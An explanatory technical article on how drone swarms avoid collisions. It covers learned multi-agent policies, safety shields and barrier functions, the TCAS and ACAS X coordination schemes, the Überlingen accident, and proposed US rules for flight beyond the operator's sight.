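A drone that isn't told a neighbour's next move may still be able to anticipate it from experience. In multi-agent reinforcement learning, simulated drones attempt the same task many thousands of times. A training program adjusts their policy, usually a neural network, so that actions that led to high rewards become more likely. The designers write the reward but leave the avoidance rule to training. If neighbours in training usually turned in a certain situation, the policy can learn to make room for the turn before it happens.

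### What a policy observes and what earns a reward

In *Communication-Free Collective Navigation for a Swarm of UAVs*, Choi, Ko and colleagues (2026) trained drones to follow a leader that was the only one to know the route. Each follower's network outputs a velocity based on the drone's own velocity and orientation, the relative positions and velocities of up to six neighbours, and a coarse grid of distances to obstacles. The distances come from lidar, a sensor that times reflected laser pulses. The researchers left the drone's own position out of the inputs so that the policy couldn't learn to depend on a particular map.

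A follower loses reward when it comes within 1.6 m of another drone, strays more than 2 m from the centre of the flock or gets within 3 m of an obstacle. It gains reward by staying level, matching the leader's altitude and keeping its neighbours in view. A collision costs 10 points and ends the run. When Choi and colleagues removed the part of the reward about the flock, the followers hovered at the start while the leader flew away. Without the part about altitude and staying level, followers drifted out of one another's view, and only 11% of runs succeeded even with no obstacles.

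Some of these rewards depend on information that a follower lacks in flight, such as which drone is the leader. The simulator can supply this information, and the drones don't need the reward after training. Many systems also train a second network, called a critic, on the state of the whole swarm. The critic predicts how much reward will follow from the current situation, and the training program favours actions that turn out better than predicted. For example, if a neighbour hidden behind a pillar is about to fly into a drone's path, a critic that receives the neighbour's velocity can predict a poor result. If the two then collide, the training program discourages the drone's last action less than it otherwise would.

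The critic is used only during training, and each drone flies with a network that has used only local data. Researchers call this arrangement centralised training with decentralised execution. It is common because a simulator can readily provide full information, which makes learning easier but is rarely available in flight.

### Neighbours that learn at the same time

Suppose drones A and B wait on opposite sides of a gap that only one can pass through at a time. A drone earns 1 point if it goes through alone, loses 10 if both go and collide, and gets nothing for waiting. If B goes with probability *q*, A's average reward for going is

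(1 − *q*) − 10*q* = 1 − 11*q*

Going therefore pays only if B goes less than about 9% of the time.

At the start of training, both drones choose at random, so *q* is 50% and going loses 4.5 points on average. Both learn to wait. Once B goes less than 9% of the time, going becomes worthwhile for A, and the same is true for B. If both start going, they collide and have to learn to wait again. Each drone's learning changes the results of the other's actions, even though the gap stays the same. For this reason, Adalat and colleagues describe the other agents' policies as non-stationary.

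Chance can break the cycle. If A happens to go slightly more often than B, B has more reason to wait, which gives A more reason to go. The drones may then settle on a convention in which A always goes first, which works like a shared rule although nobody wrote it. If all the drones use the same network, as the follower drones in Choi and colleagues' work do, the convention has to depend on a difference in what they observe, such as which is closer to the gap.

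A policy trained this way learns actions that suit the moves its neighbours usually made in training, which is the only sense in which it predicts them. There is no limit on how wrong that prediction can be. A neighbour may follow the opposite convention if it runs different software or if its operator has retrained the same network.

Penalising collisions doesn't rule them out either. With a penalty of 10 points, a shortcut with a 0.1% risk of collision lowers the expected score by 0.01 points, plus 0.1% of what the drone would have earned in the rest of the run. If the shortcut gains more than that, training favours it. Melcer, Amato and Tripakis (2024), in *Shield Decomposition for Safe Reinforcement Learning in General Partially Observable Multi-Agent Environments*, point out that the penalty ought to be infinite, but that such extreme rewards are impractical for learning. Even with an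 infinite penalty, the drone would have to collide to learn from it.

### Five drones that followed a leader without messages

In work published in January 2026, Choi and colleagues flew their policy on five quadrotors, one leader and four followers. The drones exchanged no messages and used no GPS or motion capture. Each carried a single lidar and strips of reflective tape, and the tape let the other drones distinguish it from the background up to about 10 m away. A filter tracked each neighbour and assumed that its velocity was constant, so any anticipation of a turn had to come from the network. In training, the neighbour data reached the network 0.2 s late, to match the delay on the real drones.

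The researchers compared the policy with three hand-designed methods in simulation, giving all of them the same lidar data. In PACNav, a drone follows neighbours that fly persistently in one direction. The visual projection field method steers by how large neighbours and obstacles appear. The third is a set of flocking rules that was the teacher for an earlier learned policy. The table shows the percentage of 100 runs in which all five drones reached the destination without a collision.

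| Method | No obstacles | Pillars, 10 m gaps | Pillars, 5 m gaps | Simplified forest | Detailed forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned policy | 100 | 99 | 97 | 97 | 72 |
| PACNav | 100 | 96 | 82 | 38 | 31 |
| Flocking rules | 100 | 93 | 69 | 34 | 22 |
| Visual projection field | 100 | 80 | 27 | 6 | 5 |

The learned policy had an advantage among the pillars, because the researchers trained it there but tuned the other methods in open space. The forests were new to all four methods, and the learned policy's lead was larger there. Its 28% failure rate in the detailed forest includes runs in which the followers lost the leader or a drone flew too high or too low, as well as collisions.

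The policy did worse in swarms larger than the one it was trained in. With 5 m gaps between pillars, the success rate fell from 97% with four followers to 88% with six, 56% with eight and 46% with ten. Choi and colleagues blame the width of the flock. The lidar covers only a narrow range of angles below the horizontal, so the drones stay at similar altitudes and spread out sideways. With ten followers, the flock is about 4.6 m wide and barely fits through a 5 m gap. But even without obstacles, the success rate with ten followers was only 93%, so the gaps don't explain every failure.

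The real swarm flew once at each of five sites, two indoors and three outdoors, including a patch of low trees. No drones collided, and the closest pair was 1.3 to 1.6 m apart on average. These flights show that the policy works outside the simulator, but there were too few to estimate precisely how often it fails. With no failures in five flights, the failure rate could still be as high as 45%, at 95% confidence.

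According to Choi and colleagues, most earlier swarms with learned policies flew only in simulation or depended on communication. A 2024 policy, for example, turned local observations directly into motor thrusts and transferred to real quadrotors, but its drones shared data in flight.

### Two drones that chased a third

In *Decentralized End-to-End Multi-AAV Pursuit*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave a learned policy explicit predictions of other drones' positions. Their drones chase another drone, the evader, through obstacles inside a circle with a 9 m radius. Each pursuer's network receives two images of its surroundings. One shows how close the obstacles are, based on lidar, and the other marks where the evader and the pursuer's teammates are likely to be over the next few steps.

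A separate network predicts the evader's path from its past movements. The teammates broadcast their positions and velocities, and the software assumes they will hold those velocities. Predictions further into the future have less weight in the image, which limits the harm if a teammate turns. One network controls all the pursuers, and a critic with access to the full state guided its training.

Li and colleagues tested two pursuers against an evader at five speeds and with up to nine obstacles, running 150 simulations of each combination. The pursuers caught the evader within 30 s in 94% to 100% of runs. With nine obstacles and the evader flying at 1.6 m/s, twice the pursuers' top speed, they succeeded in 95% of runs, while three hand-designed methods succeeded in 21% to 55%. OPEN, another learned method, succeeded in 98%, but it received the exact positions of the obstacles and took about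 1.6 s longer on average to catch the evader.

Li and colleagues also trained two simpler networks, one with the true velocities of the evader and teammates and one without. With the evader at 1.6 m/s and three obstacles, the network given velocities succeeded in 97% of runs and the other in 65%. Much of the benefit of prediction may therefore come from knowing the others' current velocities, without modelling their intentions.

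In outdoor flights, two pursuers surrounded an evader among obstacles without a collision, using the policy learned in simulation unchanged. Li and colleagues do not give the number of flights. The drones detected obstacles with their own lidar but received one another's positions, and the evader's, over a network. They flew at only 0.8 m/s and made ten decisions a second, so a teammate could move at most 8 cm between decisions, and a wrong guess about its next move would have little effect.

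### A shield tests the joint action

Neither swarm had a separate check that could override the network. A shield is such a check. It blocks unsafe actions whatever the network outputs, so it can protect drones during training as well as afterwards.

To build a central shield, designers write a simplified model of the swarm with a finite number of states and mark every collision as a bad state. A program then marks any state in which every joint action could lead to a marked one, and repeats this until it finds no more states to mark. The shield permits only joint actions that are certain to lead to an unmarked state. This gives recursive feasibility, since an unmarked state always has at least one permitted joint action. The marking also accounts for momentum, because the program marks states in which two drones are flying too fast to stop in time.

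A central shield needs every drone's proposed action before any of them moves. *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2021) reduces the computing load by dividing the state space among several smaller shields. In this scheme, an agent needs the approval of both shields to cross from one's area to the other's, and otherwise stays where it is. *Model-based Dynamic Shielding for Safe and Efficient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reports that agents can get stuck at these borders because the shields on either side don't share information and reject moves that are actually safe.

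### Splitting the shield between two drones

A decentralised shield instead gives each drone its own set of permitted actions, chosen so that every combination of the drones' permitted actions is safe. In the grid below, drone A can stay, move up to cell 1 or move right to cell 2. Drone B can stay, move left to cell 1 or move down to cell 2.

```
+-----+-----+
|  1  |  B  |
+-----+-----+
|  A  |  2  |
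+-----+-----+
```

A central shield would permit seven of the nine joint actions and block the two in which both drones enter the same cell.

| | B stays | B moves to 1 | B moves to 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A stays | Safe | Safe | Safe |
| A moves to 1 | Safe | Collision | Safe |
| A moves to 2 | Safe | Safe | Collision |

In 2022, Melcer and colleagues published an algorithm that splits such a table before the drones start. It picks one safe joint action, then tries to add individual actions one at a time, first for A and then for B. It accepts an action only if every new combination is safe.

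If the algorithm starts with both drones staying, it can add both of A's moves, since B isn't moving. It then has to reject both of B's moves, because each could put B in the same cell as A. A may do anything and B must stay, which leaves three joint actions. If the algorithm starts with A moving to 1 and B moving to 2, it can also let either drone stay, but it has to reject A's move to 2 and B's move to 1. Each drone then has one cell to itself, and four joint actions remain. No split can keep more than four here, so the drones lose at least three of the seven safe joint actions.

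In the first split, A has what Melcer and colleagues call "right of way". Both splits are safe, but the drones must have the same one installed before take-off. The shield is therefore another shared rule, which a program has computed for every state of the model.

Each drone must also be able to track the shield's state without knowing which action the other drone took. If two joint actions look the same to a drone but require different restrictions afterwards, the algorithm leaves one of them out.

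Decentralising a shield usually rules out few additional joint actions. In Melcer and colleagues' grid tests, two agents with five actions each had 25 joint actions. The central shield permitted 23.3 of them on average and the decentralised one 22.1. But these averages include many states in which the agents are far apart and hardly need a shield. Most of the restrictions apply when the agents are close together, as they could be most of the time in a dense swarm.

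Neither shield allowed a violation in any test, and agents with the decentralised shield earned similar rewards to those with the central one. In a version where agents had momentum and could observe each other's positions but not velocities, unshielded agents caused 116 violations in 100 runs from random starts. Shielded agents caused none, because the shield can calculate velocities from successive positions.

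The tests had only two agents, and the size of a central shield tends to grow exponentially with the number of agents. Even the two-agent shield with momentum had 170,348 states before Melcer and colleagues removed redundant ones. The guarantee also depends on the simplified model being right, and they went through several versions of their models, "each containing subtle but serious bugs". *Learned Shields for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, a later paper by Melcer, Amato and Tripakis, presents shields learned without such a model, but only for agents that can observe everything.

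A fixed split may also suit the task badly. In the grid above, the better split depends on whether A's goal lies beyond cell 1 or cell 2. Adalat and colleagues prepare several splits in advance, each based on a set of promises such as "B will never enter cell 1". A program checks each set as a whole, and training then selects the one that earns the team the most reward. The earlier *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems* (2024) puts the agents in a fixed order, and each may rely only on the promises of those before it. Checking the promises together removes the need for an order.

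### When drones observe different things

The 2022 algorithm requires all agents to have the same information about safety. In a real swarm, drone A may detect a drone that drone B can't, so B's permitted actions must be safe in every situation that looks the same to B.

Melcer and colleagues' 2024 paper gives an example with two agents that each choose between two actions. In one state their choices must match, and in the other they must differ. Only the first agent can tell which state they are in. The agents are safe if the second always makes the same choice, because the first can then adapt to it. If the first agent's choice is fixed instead, the second has to adapt without knowing the state. The drone with the poorer view should therefore act predictably.

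Finding such an assignment for all states at once is much harder than splitting one table. No algorithm can solve every case of the problem, so Melcer and colleagues use one that always finishes but sometimes fails to find a shield that exists. In one test, agents could detect each other only within two cells. The method succeeded because agents farther apart than that can't collide in one step. Agents caused 113 violations in 100 runs without a shield and none with one.

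In a harder test, agents could see only the squares next to them and had to move at every step, like aircraft that can't hover. Each could briefly switch on a light that revealed other agents up to five squares away, then had to wait for it to recharge. A shield with memory of the previous step did much better than one without, because a recent sighting of another agent narrows down where that agent can be now.

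*Generating Local Shields for Decentralised Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Yang and Yoshida, 2026) builds shields with a longer memory. Each agent's shield keeps a list of all the situations the swarm could be in, given what the agent has observed so far, and allows only actions that are safe in all of them. This can work even for agents that observe nothing, if the shield takes them through a fixed sequence of safe positions.

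In their tests, agents on small grids chose at random among the permitted actions. Two unshielded agents on a 4 × 4 grid collided in 73% of runs, and three agents in 97%. No shielded agents collided, but a cautious shield often kept them in place, and two agents reached their targets in only about 5% of runs. With a more permissive shield and a view of two cells, two agents reached their targets in 93% of runs.

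The permissive shield sometimes could not guarantee that any action was safe. With three agents on the same grid, this happened in 41% of runs when they could see one cell away, and in 2% when they could see two. Yang and Yoshida count these runs separately from collisions. A drone in that position would still have to act, and without a fallback manoeuvre the shield would not protect it. Better sensors may therefore protect such a swarm more than a better-trained policy would.

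### Barriers that a network learns

Grids with a few cells are a crude model of flight, whereas control barrier functions work with continuous positions and velocities. Deriving a barrier function by hand is difficult for complicated dynamics, so some researchers train a neural network to act as one, often called a learned barrier certificate. The training program samples many states and adjusts the network until its output is positive in safe states and negative in unsafe ones, and never falls faster than the barrier condition allows.

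Training checks the safety condition only at sampled states, so it does not prove that the condition holds everywhere. Suppose a network satisfies the condition at a million randomly chosen states. At 95% confidence, it could still fail at up to three in every million states drawn the same way. A swarm of 100 drones that each decide five times a second makes 1.8 million decisions an hour, so about five failures an hour would be consistent with the test. Not every failure leads to a collision, but random samples may hardly cover the boundary between safe and unsafe states, where a safety filter mainly intervenes.

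The network becomes a certificate only when someone proves that the condition holds in every state, including those between the samples. Xu, Sayed and Alrifaee (2026), in *Safeguarding Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Connected and Automated Vehicles*, report that one family of learned barriers, GCBF+, scales to more than a thousand agents but remains unverified. Its tests are evidence that the method works in the simulated conditions, but they don't provide the guarantee that a proven barrier function would.

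### Why half each is not enough over a whole cycle

In their November 2026 paper, Xu and colleagues derive the barrier function by hand instead of learning it. A learned policy proposes each road vehicle's acceleration and steering, and a filter based on the barrier function corrects the proposal. The filter predicts the path each vehicle would take if it braked to a stop along its route. The smallest gap between two vehicles on these paths is their safety margin, and the filter limits how much of that margin they can use up in one cycle.

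Both vehicles affect the margin, so they have to share the limit. In continuous time, each can take half, because the margin's rate of change is the sum of one part from each vehicle. Over a whole cycle, the total change in the margin is no longer a sum of separate parts from each vehicle.

The same problem can occur with drones. Suppose A and B are braking as they fly towards each other along an east–west line, and would stop with their centres 2 m apart. The filter allows this distance to shrink by 0.2 m in the current cycle, to 1.8 m. Each drone may use half of that reduction, so it may choose any new path that ends at least 1.9 m from where the other would have stopped.

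A chooses a path that ends 0.19 m closer to B and 0.6 m further north. That endpoint is 1.91 m from B's old stopping point, so A's check succeeds. B makes the mirror-image choice, also to the north, and its check succeeds too. But because both move north by the same amount, the sidesteps cancel out, as in a reciprocal dance, and the drones end up only 1.62 m apart.

The error shrinks as the cycle gets shorter, because each drone sidesteps less per cycle. A sidestep of 0.6 m lets each drone come almost 10 cm closer than its half of the limit, but a sidestep of 6 cm lets it come only 1 mm closer. Making the sidestep ten times smaller makes the error a hundred times smaller, so the error vanishes in continuous time.

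Xu and colleagues solve this by measuring both movements along a direction fixed in advance, which in the example is the line between the two old stopping points. Each drone may move at most 0.1 m along that line towards the other, however far it moves sideways. The distance between them along the line therefore stays at least 1.8 m, and the true distance can't be less. Both drones can calculate the line from the same data, so neither needs to know the other's choice.

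The shares can be unequal as long as they add up to the whole limit. Xu and colleagues give the larger share to the vehicle that is approaching the other, because a vehicle moving away does not need it. The method reduces to the halfway planes in Schildbach's CMC when the vehicles are identical and round, their shares are equal, and the filter lets them use the whole margin at once. Xu and colleagues extend the method to rectangular vehicles that turn.

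### What the road tests found

Xu and colleagues tested the filters with ten learned policies whose training they had stopped early, so that the policies drove fast and collided often. In each of 60 one-minute runs, 12 to 16 vehicles shared a simulated roundabout or intersection. A run lost its guarantee if the vehicles ever reached a state where the planned braking would no longer have kept them all safe.

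| Filter | Collisions per km | Runs that lost the guarantee | Switches to braking per 1,000 decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.39 | 60 | – |
| Best filter that looks only one step ahead | 0.25 | 60 | – |
| Braking paths, half each | 0 | 4 | 4.7 |
| Braking paths, fixed direction | 0 | 0 | 3.3 |
| Full braking whenever the check fails | 0 | 0 | 65.7 |

The half-and-half split lost its guarantee in four runs, but no collision followed. The flaw in the proof can therefore occur in practice, though the tests did not show that it causes crashes. The number of collisions depended much more on whether the vehicles looked ahead to the end of braking than on how they shared the limit.

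A central version of the filter was just as safe but became too slow for the 0.1 s cycle with 20 or more vehicles. The decentralised version took 8 ms on average even with 50 vehicles, because each vehicle needs to consider only the others it could reach before stopping.

The same experiments show why a learned policy needs a filter. Xu and colleagues fully trained other policies with a reward based on the braking paths. Without a filter, these policies collided 0.05 times per km on their training map but 0.59 times per km on a new map. Training with the filter on also improved the ten unsafe policies. Their collision rate when driving without the filter fell from 0.89 to 0.04 per km, and no vehicles collided during this training.

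Xu and colleagues also replaced 1,264 recorded human drivers on a real roundabout with simulated vehicles. The human drivers entered ahead of a circulating car half the time when it was 3.9 s away. The simulated vehicles entered half the time when it was 1.4 s away. One reason is that the simulated vehicles received the other vehicles' routes, while a human driver can't be sure whether the approaching car will leave the roundabout first. The policies also ignored the right of way and sometimes made the circulating car brake.

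All of this evidence comes from simulated cars that drove in two dimensions along known lanes and moved exactly as the filter's model predicted. Every vehicle broadcast its state and route in every cycle, and the messages arrived without delay. A drone in wind may not stop where its filter predicts, and its neighbours' broadcasts may arrive several cycles late. The error in the half-and-half split is geometric, so it affects drones too, but how often they would lose their guarantee because of it depends on their speeds, their cycle time and how close together they fly.

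## How does aviation coordinate avoidance in shared airspace?

In Xu and colleagues' simulations, all the vehicles ran the same filter and broadcast their routes to one another. Outside its own swarm, a drone may meet a helicopter, a glider or another company's delivery drone that does neither. Crewed aviation has dealt with a similar problem for decades. Two airliners from different airlines may both have to dodge within the same few seconds, and their manoeuvres must be compatible.

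### Three layers of separation

*Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) describes three layers of protection. Strategic separation keeps routes apart before the flight, for example by having eastbound aircraft fly at odd altitudes and westbound aircraft at even ones. Tactical separation deals with the conflicts that remain in flight, through instructions from air traffic controllers or through pilots watching for other aircraft. Collision avoidance acts mainly in the last minute before a possible collision, and works independently of the controllers so that it can still help if they make a mistake.

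Jet airliners now collide about once in every 650 million flight hours. That rate is almost a hundred times lower than in 1970, although traffic has grown eightfold. Private and other light aircraft in the United States collide about once in every four million hours. Katz and colleagues attribute this higher rate to several causes, including crowded airspace near airports, pilots' reliance on their own eyes and a lack of collision avoidance equipment.

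### One climbs and the other descends

Most airliners carry the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System, TCAS II. It relies on transponders, which are radios that reply to a query with the aircraft's identity and altitude. TCAS calculates the distance to the other aircraft from how long the reply takes. It queries nearby aircraft every five seconds, or every second if the threat is greater, and predicts both aircraft's paths by assuming constant velocity. If the aircraft are likely to pass too close, it gives the pilots a resolution advisory, which tells them to climb, descend or limit their vertical speed.

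To choose this advice, TCAS first simulates a standard climb and a standard descent, allowing five seconds for the pilots to react, and picks the direction that gives more vertical separation. It then picks the weakest advice in that direction that gives enough separation. In an example from Katz and colleagues, the aircraft needs 400 ft (122 m) of vertical separation. Stopping its climb would not provide that much, so TCAS tells the pilots to descend at 1,500 ft/min.

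Suppose aircraft A and B are flying level at the same altitude and will meet in 25 s. Their crews take 5 s to react, then climb or descend at 1,500 ft/min for the remaining 20 s. Each aircraft changes altitude by 500 ft, ignoring the time needed to reach that rate. The table shows the vertical separation when they meet.

| | B climbs | B descends |
|---|---|---|
| A climbs | 0 ft | 1,000 ft |
| A descends | 1,000 ft | 0 ft |

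If each aircraft assumed that the other would stay level, it would expect 500 ft of separation whether it climbed or descended. Identical software could then easily send both up.

TCAS prevents this by having one aircraft choose first. Every Mode S transponder, the type that TCAS uses, has its own address, and the aircraft with the lower address leads. If the leader selects a climb, it sends the message "Do Not Climb", and the follower must select from the manoeuvres that take it down. The message doesn't need to include the leader's climb rate, because from the same altitude any climb is compatible with any descent. The two sets of permitted manoeuvres therefore satisfy the condition *P* × *Q* ⊆ *S* for safe independent choices.

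In simulations cited by Katz and colleagues, TCAS cuts the risk of collision by a factor of about 8 if one aircraft has it, and about 62 if both have it and follow its advice. The second figure is close to the 64 that two independent eightfold reductions would give, which suggests that the two aircraft's manoeuvres rarely interfere with each other.

### The collision over Überlingen

The factor of 62 depends on both crews following TCAS's advice. On 1 July 2002, a Tupolev passenger jet and a Boeing cargo jet were on a collision course over Überlingen in southern Germany. A controller told the Tupolev's crew to descend. Seconds later, TCAS told them to climb and told the Boeing's crew to descend. The Tupolev's crew followed the controller and the Boeing's crew followed TCAS, so both aircraft descended and collided, killing all 71 people on board.

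The two TCAS units had chosen compatible manoeuvres, but the message between them restricted only the advice the units could give, and the crews decided what the aircraft did. Katz and colleagues see the accident as an example of what can happen when people behave very differently from how TCAS assumes they will.

Under current procedures, pilots give a resolution advisory priority over a controller's instruction. Controllers must stop giving an aircraft separation instructions once they learn that its crew is responding to an advisory. Until then, the controller doesn't know about the crew's manoeuvre and may give an instruction that conflicts with it.

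A drone's autopilot can carry out an avoidance command without a crew, but it may still receive conflicting commands from an operator or a swarm controller. Designers must therefore decide before the flight which command takes priority. In the outdoor flights by Phillips and colleagues, the onboard collision check overrode a ground station's command that sent every drone to the same point.

### Treating the other aircraft's acceleration as random

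As air traffic grew, TCAS gave more unnecessary alerts, and its many hand-written rules made it hard to adapt. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) began supporting a successor, the Airborne Collision Avoidance System X (ACAS X), in the early 2010s.

ACAS X replaces most of the rules with a table that lists the expected penalty for each manoeuvre in each situation. The system picks the manoeuvre with the lowest expected penalty. For vertical manoeuvres, the table defines a situation by the two aircraft's difference in altitude, their vertical speeds, the previous advice and the time left until they are too close horizontally.

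To compute these costs, the designers treat the other aircraft's acceleration as random, drawn from a bell curve centred on zero. They therefore assume that it will probably keep roughly its current velocity but may accelerate in either direction. They also treat the pilot's reaction time as random. A collision has a very high cost, while giving, strengthening or reversing advice has a small one. The designers then use dynamic programming, which works backwards from the moment when the aircraft would meet.

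As a simplified example, suppose a drone and another aircraft, the intruder, fly at numbered altitude levels. In each step, the intruder has a 25% chance of moving up one level and a 25% chance of moving down one; otherwise it stays at its level. The drone can stay at its level without penalty, or climb or descend one level for a penalty of 1. If the two aircraft are at the same level when they meet, the penalty is 100.

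Suppose the drone and the intruder are at the same level with one step left. If the drone stays, they collide with 50% probability, so the expected cost is 50. If it climbs, they collide only if the intruder also climbs, which has a 25% probability, so the expected cost is 1 + 25 = 26. If the intruder were one level above, the drone could descend out of its reach for a cost of 1.

The calculation for two steps uses these results. If the drone stays, half the time the aircraft will still be level, with a future penalty of 26, and half the time they will be one level apart, with a future penalty of 1, so the average is 13.5. The table shows the results for a drone and an intruder at the same level.

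| Steps left | Cost of staying | Cost of climbing | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 26 | Climb |
| 2 | 13.5 | 8 | Climb |
| 3 | 4.6 | 3.7 | Climb |
| 4 | 2.6 | 2.8 | Stay |

With four steps left, waiting is slightly better, because the intruder may move away by itself and the drone still has time to react. Under the optimised policies that Katz and colleagues describe, it can also be best to wait when two aircraft are flying level at almost the same altitude, until it is clearer which will end up higher. These policies give no advice when a collision is so close that neither climbing nor descending would prevent it.

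ACAS X allows for measurement errors by averaging each action's penalty over the situations the aircraft might be in. Suppose one step is left and the intruder is equally likely to be one level above or one level below the drone. Climbing has a penalty of 1 if the intruder is below and 51 if it is above, which averages 26. Staying has a penalty of 25, so the drone stays.

As with Zhang and colleagues' planner, moves that are unlikely under the random model have little effect on the result, so a collision may still be possible even when the expected cost is low.

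Another aircraft using ACAS X doesn't accelerate at random, because it is dodging too. In the example, climbing and descending have the same cost when the two aircraft are level. If both break the tie by climbing, they stay level. ACAS X therefore uses the same messages as TCAS, in which the aircraft with the lower address leads, and adds a large cost to any manoeuvre that the message forbids. This also lets an aircraft with ACAS X coordinate with one that still has TCAS.

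### Versions for drones

ACAS Xa, the version for large aircraft, is meant to replace TCAS. ACAS Xu is for uncrewed aircraft, and ACAS sXu is for small uncrewed aircraft. *Collision Risk and Operational Impact of Speed Change Advisories* (2022) describes another version, ACAS Xr, for helicopters and air taxis. Uncrewed aircraft often climb more slowly than airliners, so their versions use gentler vertical manoeuvres and can also tell the aircraft to turn.

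Turns are harder to coordinate than climbs. If one aircraft goes up, the other should always go down, but the right combination of turns depends on how the aircraft meet. Two aircraft that meet head-on should both turn right or both turn left, but if one is overtaking the other, they should turn in opposite directions. When their paths cross at an angle, the best combination is less clear. The leader in ACAS Xu therefore looks up its own turn in one table and the message for the follower in another. The designers computed the second table in much the same way as the first, but with messages in place of manoeuvres.

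Quadrotors can also slow down or hover, but Katz and colleagues report that studies found little benefit from speed changes in the short time available for collision avoidance. Speed changes may be more useful earlier, when the aircraft are farther apart.

A small drone also needs a way to tell its neighbour which way not to turn. *A Survey on Detection, Tracking, and Classification of Aerial Threats* (2022) describes ACAS sXu as a decentralised system that detects other aircraft with sensors, usually radar, or through a shared data link. A drone with only sensors can react to its neighbour but can't send it that message.

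In May 2023, the FAA asked for comments on which link small drones should use to communicate with each other. GAO's *Transforming Aviation* (2026), a report by the US Congress's audit agency, says that work to adapt ACAS for drones flying beyond their operators' sight was still in its early stages in February 2026. The FAA envisions ACAS using data from direct links between aircraft, but officials said they had no long-term plan for the technology and that industry should determine its own needs. Messages between small drones may also arrive much later than in the simplified examples above, as the tests of broadcast plans showed.

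### Why ordinary separation standards don't suit a formation

Safety analysts count a near mid-air collision when two aircraft come within 500 ft (152 m) horizontally and 100 ft (30 m) vertically of each other. They chose these distances for crewed aircraft. Phillips and colleagues flew eight drones in a shared area of 7,800 m². If that area were square, its diagonal would be only 125 m, so any two drones within 30 m of each other vertically would count as having nearly collided, even if both were hovering safely.

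Phillips and colleagues warn that a system designed for large separations would give constant false alarms in a swarm. Suppose two drones in formation are 5 m apart and drift towards each other at 0.2 m/s. They would touch after 25 s, but either could correct the drift long before then. A system that advised a manoeuvre 25 s before a collision, as in the airliner example, would break up the formation.

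Researchers have proposed smaller near-collision distances for small drones. These would help drones from different operators pass each other, but might still be too large for drones flying in formation a metre or two apart. *Demonstrating ViSafe* (2025) states that avoidance systems for large drones choose from fairly simple manoeuvres, while small drones in dense airspace need finer control.

A drone in a swarm also has many neighbours to avoid, whereas most encounters in ordinary airspace involve only one intruder. When there are several intruders, ACAS X scores each manoeuvre separately for each one, then picks the manoeuvre with the best worst-case score. With equally close intruders to the left and right, the best choice may be not to turn. The separate scores don't account for how the intruders will react to one another, which matters much more in a swarm.

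A swarm might therefore use one method to avoid collisions between its members and another to avoid outside aircraft. But a drone that dodges a helicopter may fly into a teammate, so the method used between members has to leave room for such a manoeuvre, or the whole swarm has to move together.

### Reserving routes before take-off

Drone operators can avoid many of these encounters by comparing routes in advance, which regulators call strategic deconfliction. For example, if one delivery drone reserves a crossing point from 10:00 to 10:01, another operator's drone can cross at 10:02 or fly at a different altitude. If both drones keep to their plans, neither has to detect the other. A second service, conformance monitoring, checks that each drone stays within its reserved airspace.

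If two operators check the list of reservations at the same moment, both may find the crossing free and reserve it, so the system has to put the requests in order and make the later operator check again. Unlike a drone in flight, a drone on the ground can safely wait for the answer.

Companies in the Dallas–Fort Worth area already coordinate routes this way. GAO visited the site, where operators deliver packages and collect data for the FAA. The FAA says the companies have shown that industry can effectively govern many aspects of such a system, because they committed to a common standard for exchanging data.

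In Unmanned Airspace's *The FAA's BVLOS NPRM*, Reinaldo Negron of Wing, a drone delivery company, argues that operational data and an independent review by the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory validate the method for sharing airspace with other drones. Wing has a commercial interest in rules that accept the method.

A swarm could reserve one block of airspace for all its members, which would keep other participating operators out. The members would still need another way to avoid each other, since they may fly a few metres apart and change direction several times a second.

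### What the United States requires in late 2026

The FAA has proposed new rules, known as Part 108, for drones that fly beyond their operators' sight. The legal deadline for issuing the final version is 7 December. *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026) reported on 3 December that it was still under White House review, where it had been since 10 July. The existing rules for small drones, Part 107, therefore still apply.

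| | Part 107, in force | Part 108, as proposed in August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Flight beyond the operator's sight | Needs a waiver or exemption | Needs a permit or certificate |
| Detect and avoid | The operator watches for other aircraft; waiver applicants explain how they will detect and avoid them | Drones automatically avoid aircraft that broadcast their position; some must also detect aircraft that don't |
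| Right of way | Drones yield to all other aircraft | Drones yield to crewed aircraft that broadcast their position, and to all crewed aircraft in certain places |
| Sharing of flight plans | No general requirement | Strategic deconfliction for several types of operation |
| Several drones at once | One drone per pilot without a waiver | The FAA decides case by case |

By December 2025, the FAA had approved more than 1,000 waivers for flight beyond the operator's sight. GAO found that most of these waivers rely on receivers for ADS-B, a system in which aircraft broadcast their GPS position and velocity at least once a second. One operator said its drones could detect such aircraft a few miles away. Gliders and some other aircraft don't have to carry ADS-B, so light-aircraft groups want drone operators to use cameras, microphones or ground radar as well. But microphones pick up wind and traffic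 noise, cameras can confuse aircraft with birds, and a ground radar ties the operator to one area.

ADS-B does little to keep drones apart. The FAA generally prohibits small drones from transmitting it, partly because so many of them could saturate the frequency. A drone with an ADS-B receiver may therefore detect a helicopter several kilometres away but not another drone beside it. Under a separate rule, Remote ID, drones broadcast their identity and position by Wi-Fi or Bluetooth. The range of these broadcasts varies greatly, and officials said they had not designed Remote ID to help crewed aircraft detect drones.

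Under the proposed Part 108, drones would generally fly no higher than 400 ft (122 m). The FAA's *Privacy Impact Assessment* (2025) describes strategic deconfliction and conformance monitoring as key to bringing drones into the national airspace. The FAA would certify companies to provide these services, and according to its *BVLOS Fact Sheet*, an operator could also be its own provider.

The change to right of way is the most disputed part. A drone would have priority over a crewed aircraft that was not broadcasting its position, except around busy airports, near aircraft taking off or landing, and over the most densely populated areas. Around those airports and over those populated areas, drones would also have to detect aircraft that don't broadcast. According to the FAA's *Normalizing Unmanned Aircraft Systems Beyond Visual Line of Sight Operations* (2026), more than half of about 3,100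 comments discussed right of way. Many objected that the rules would vary confusingly from place to place, or that crewed aircraft could not practically give way to drones. Others feared that the equipment for detecting aircraft that don't broadcast would be too expensive.

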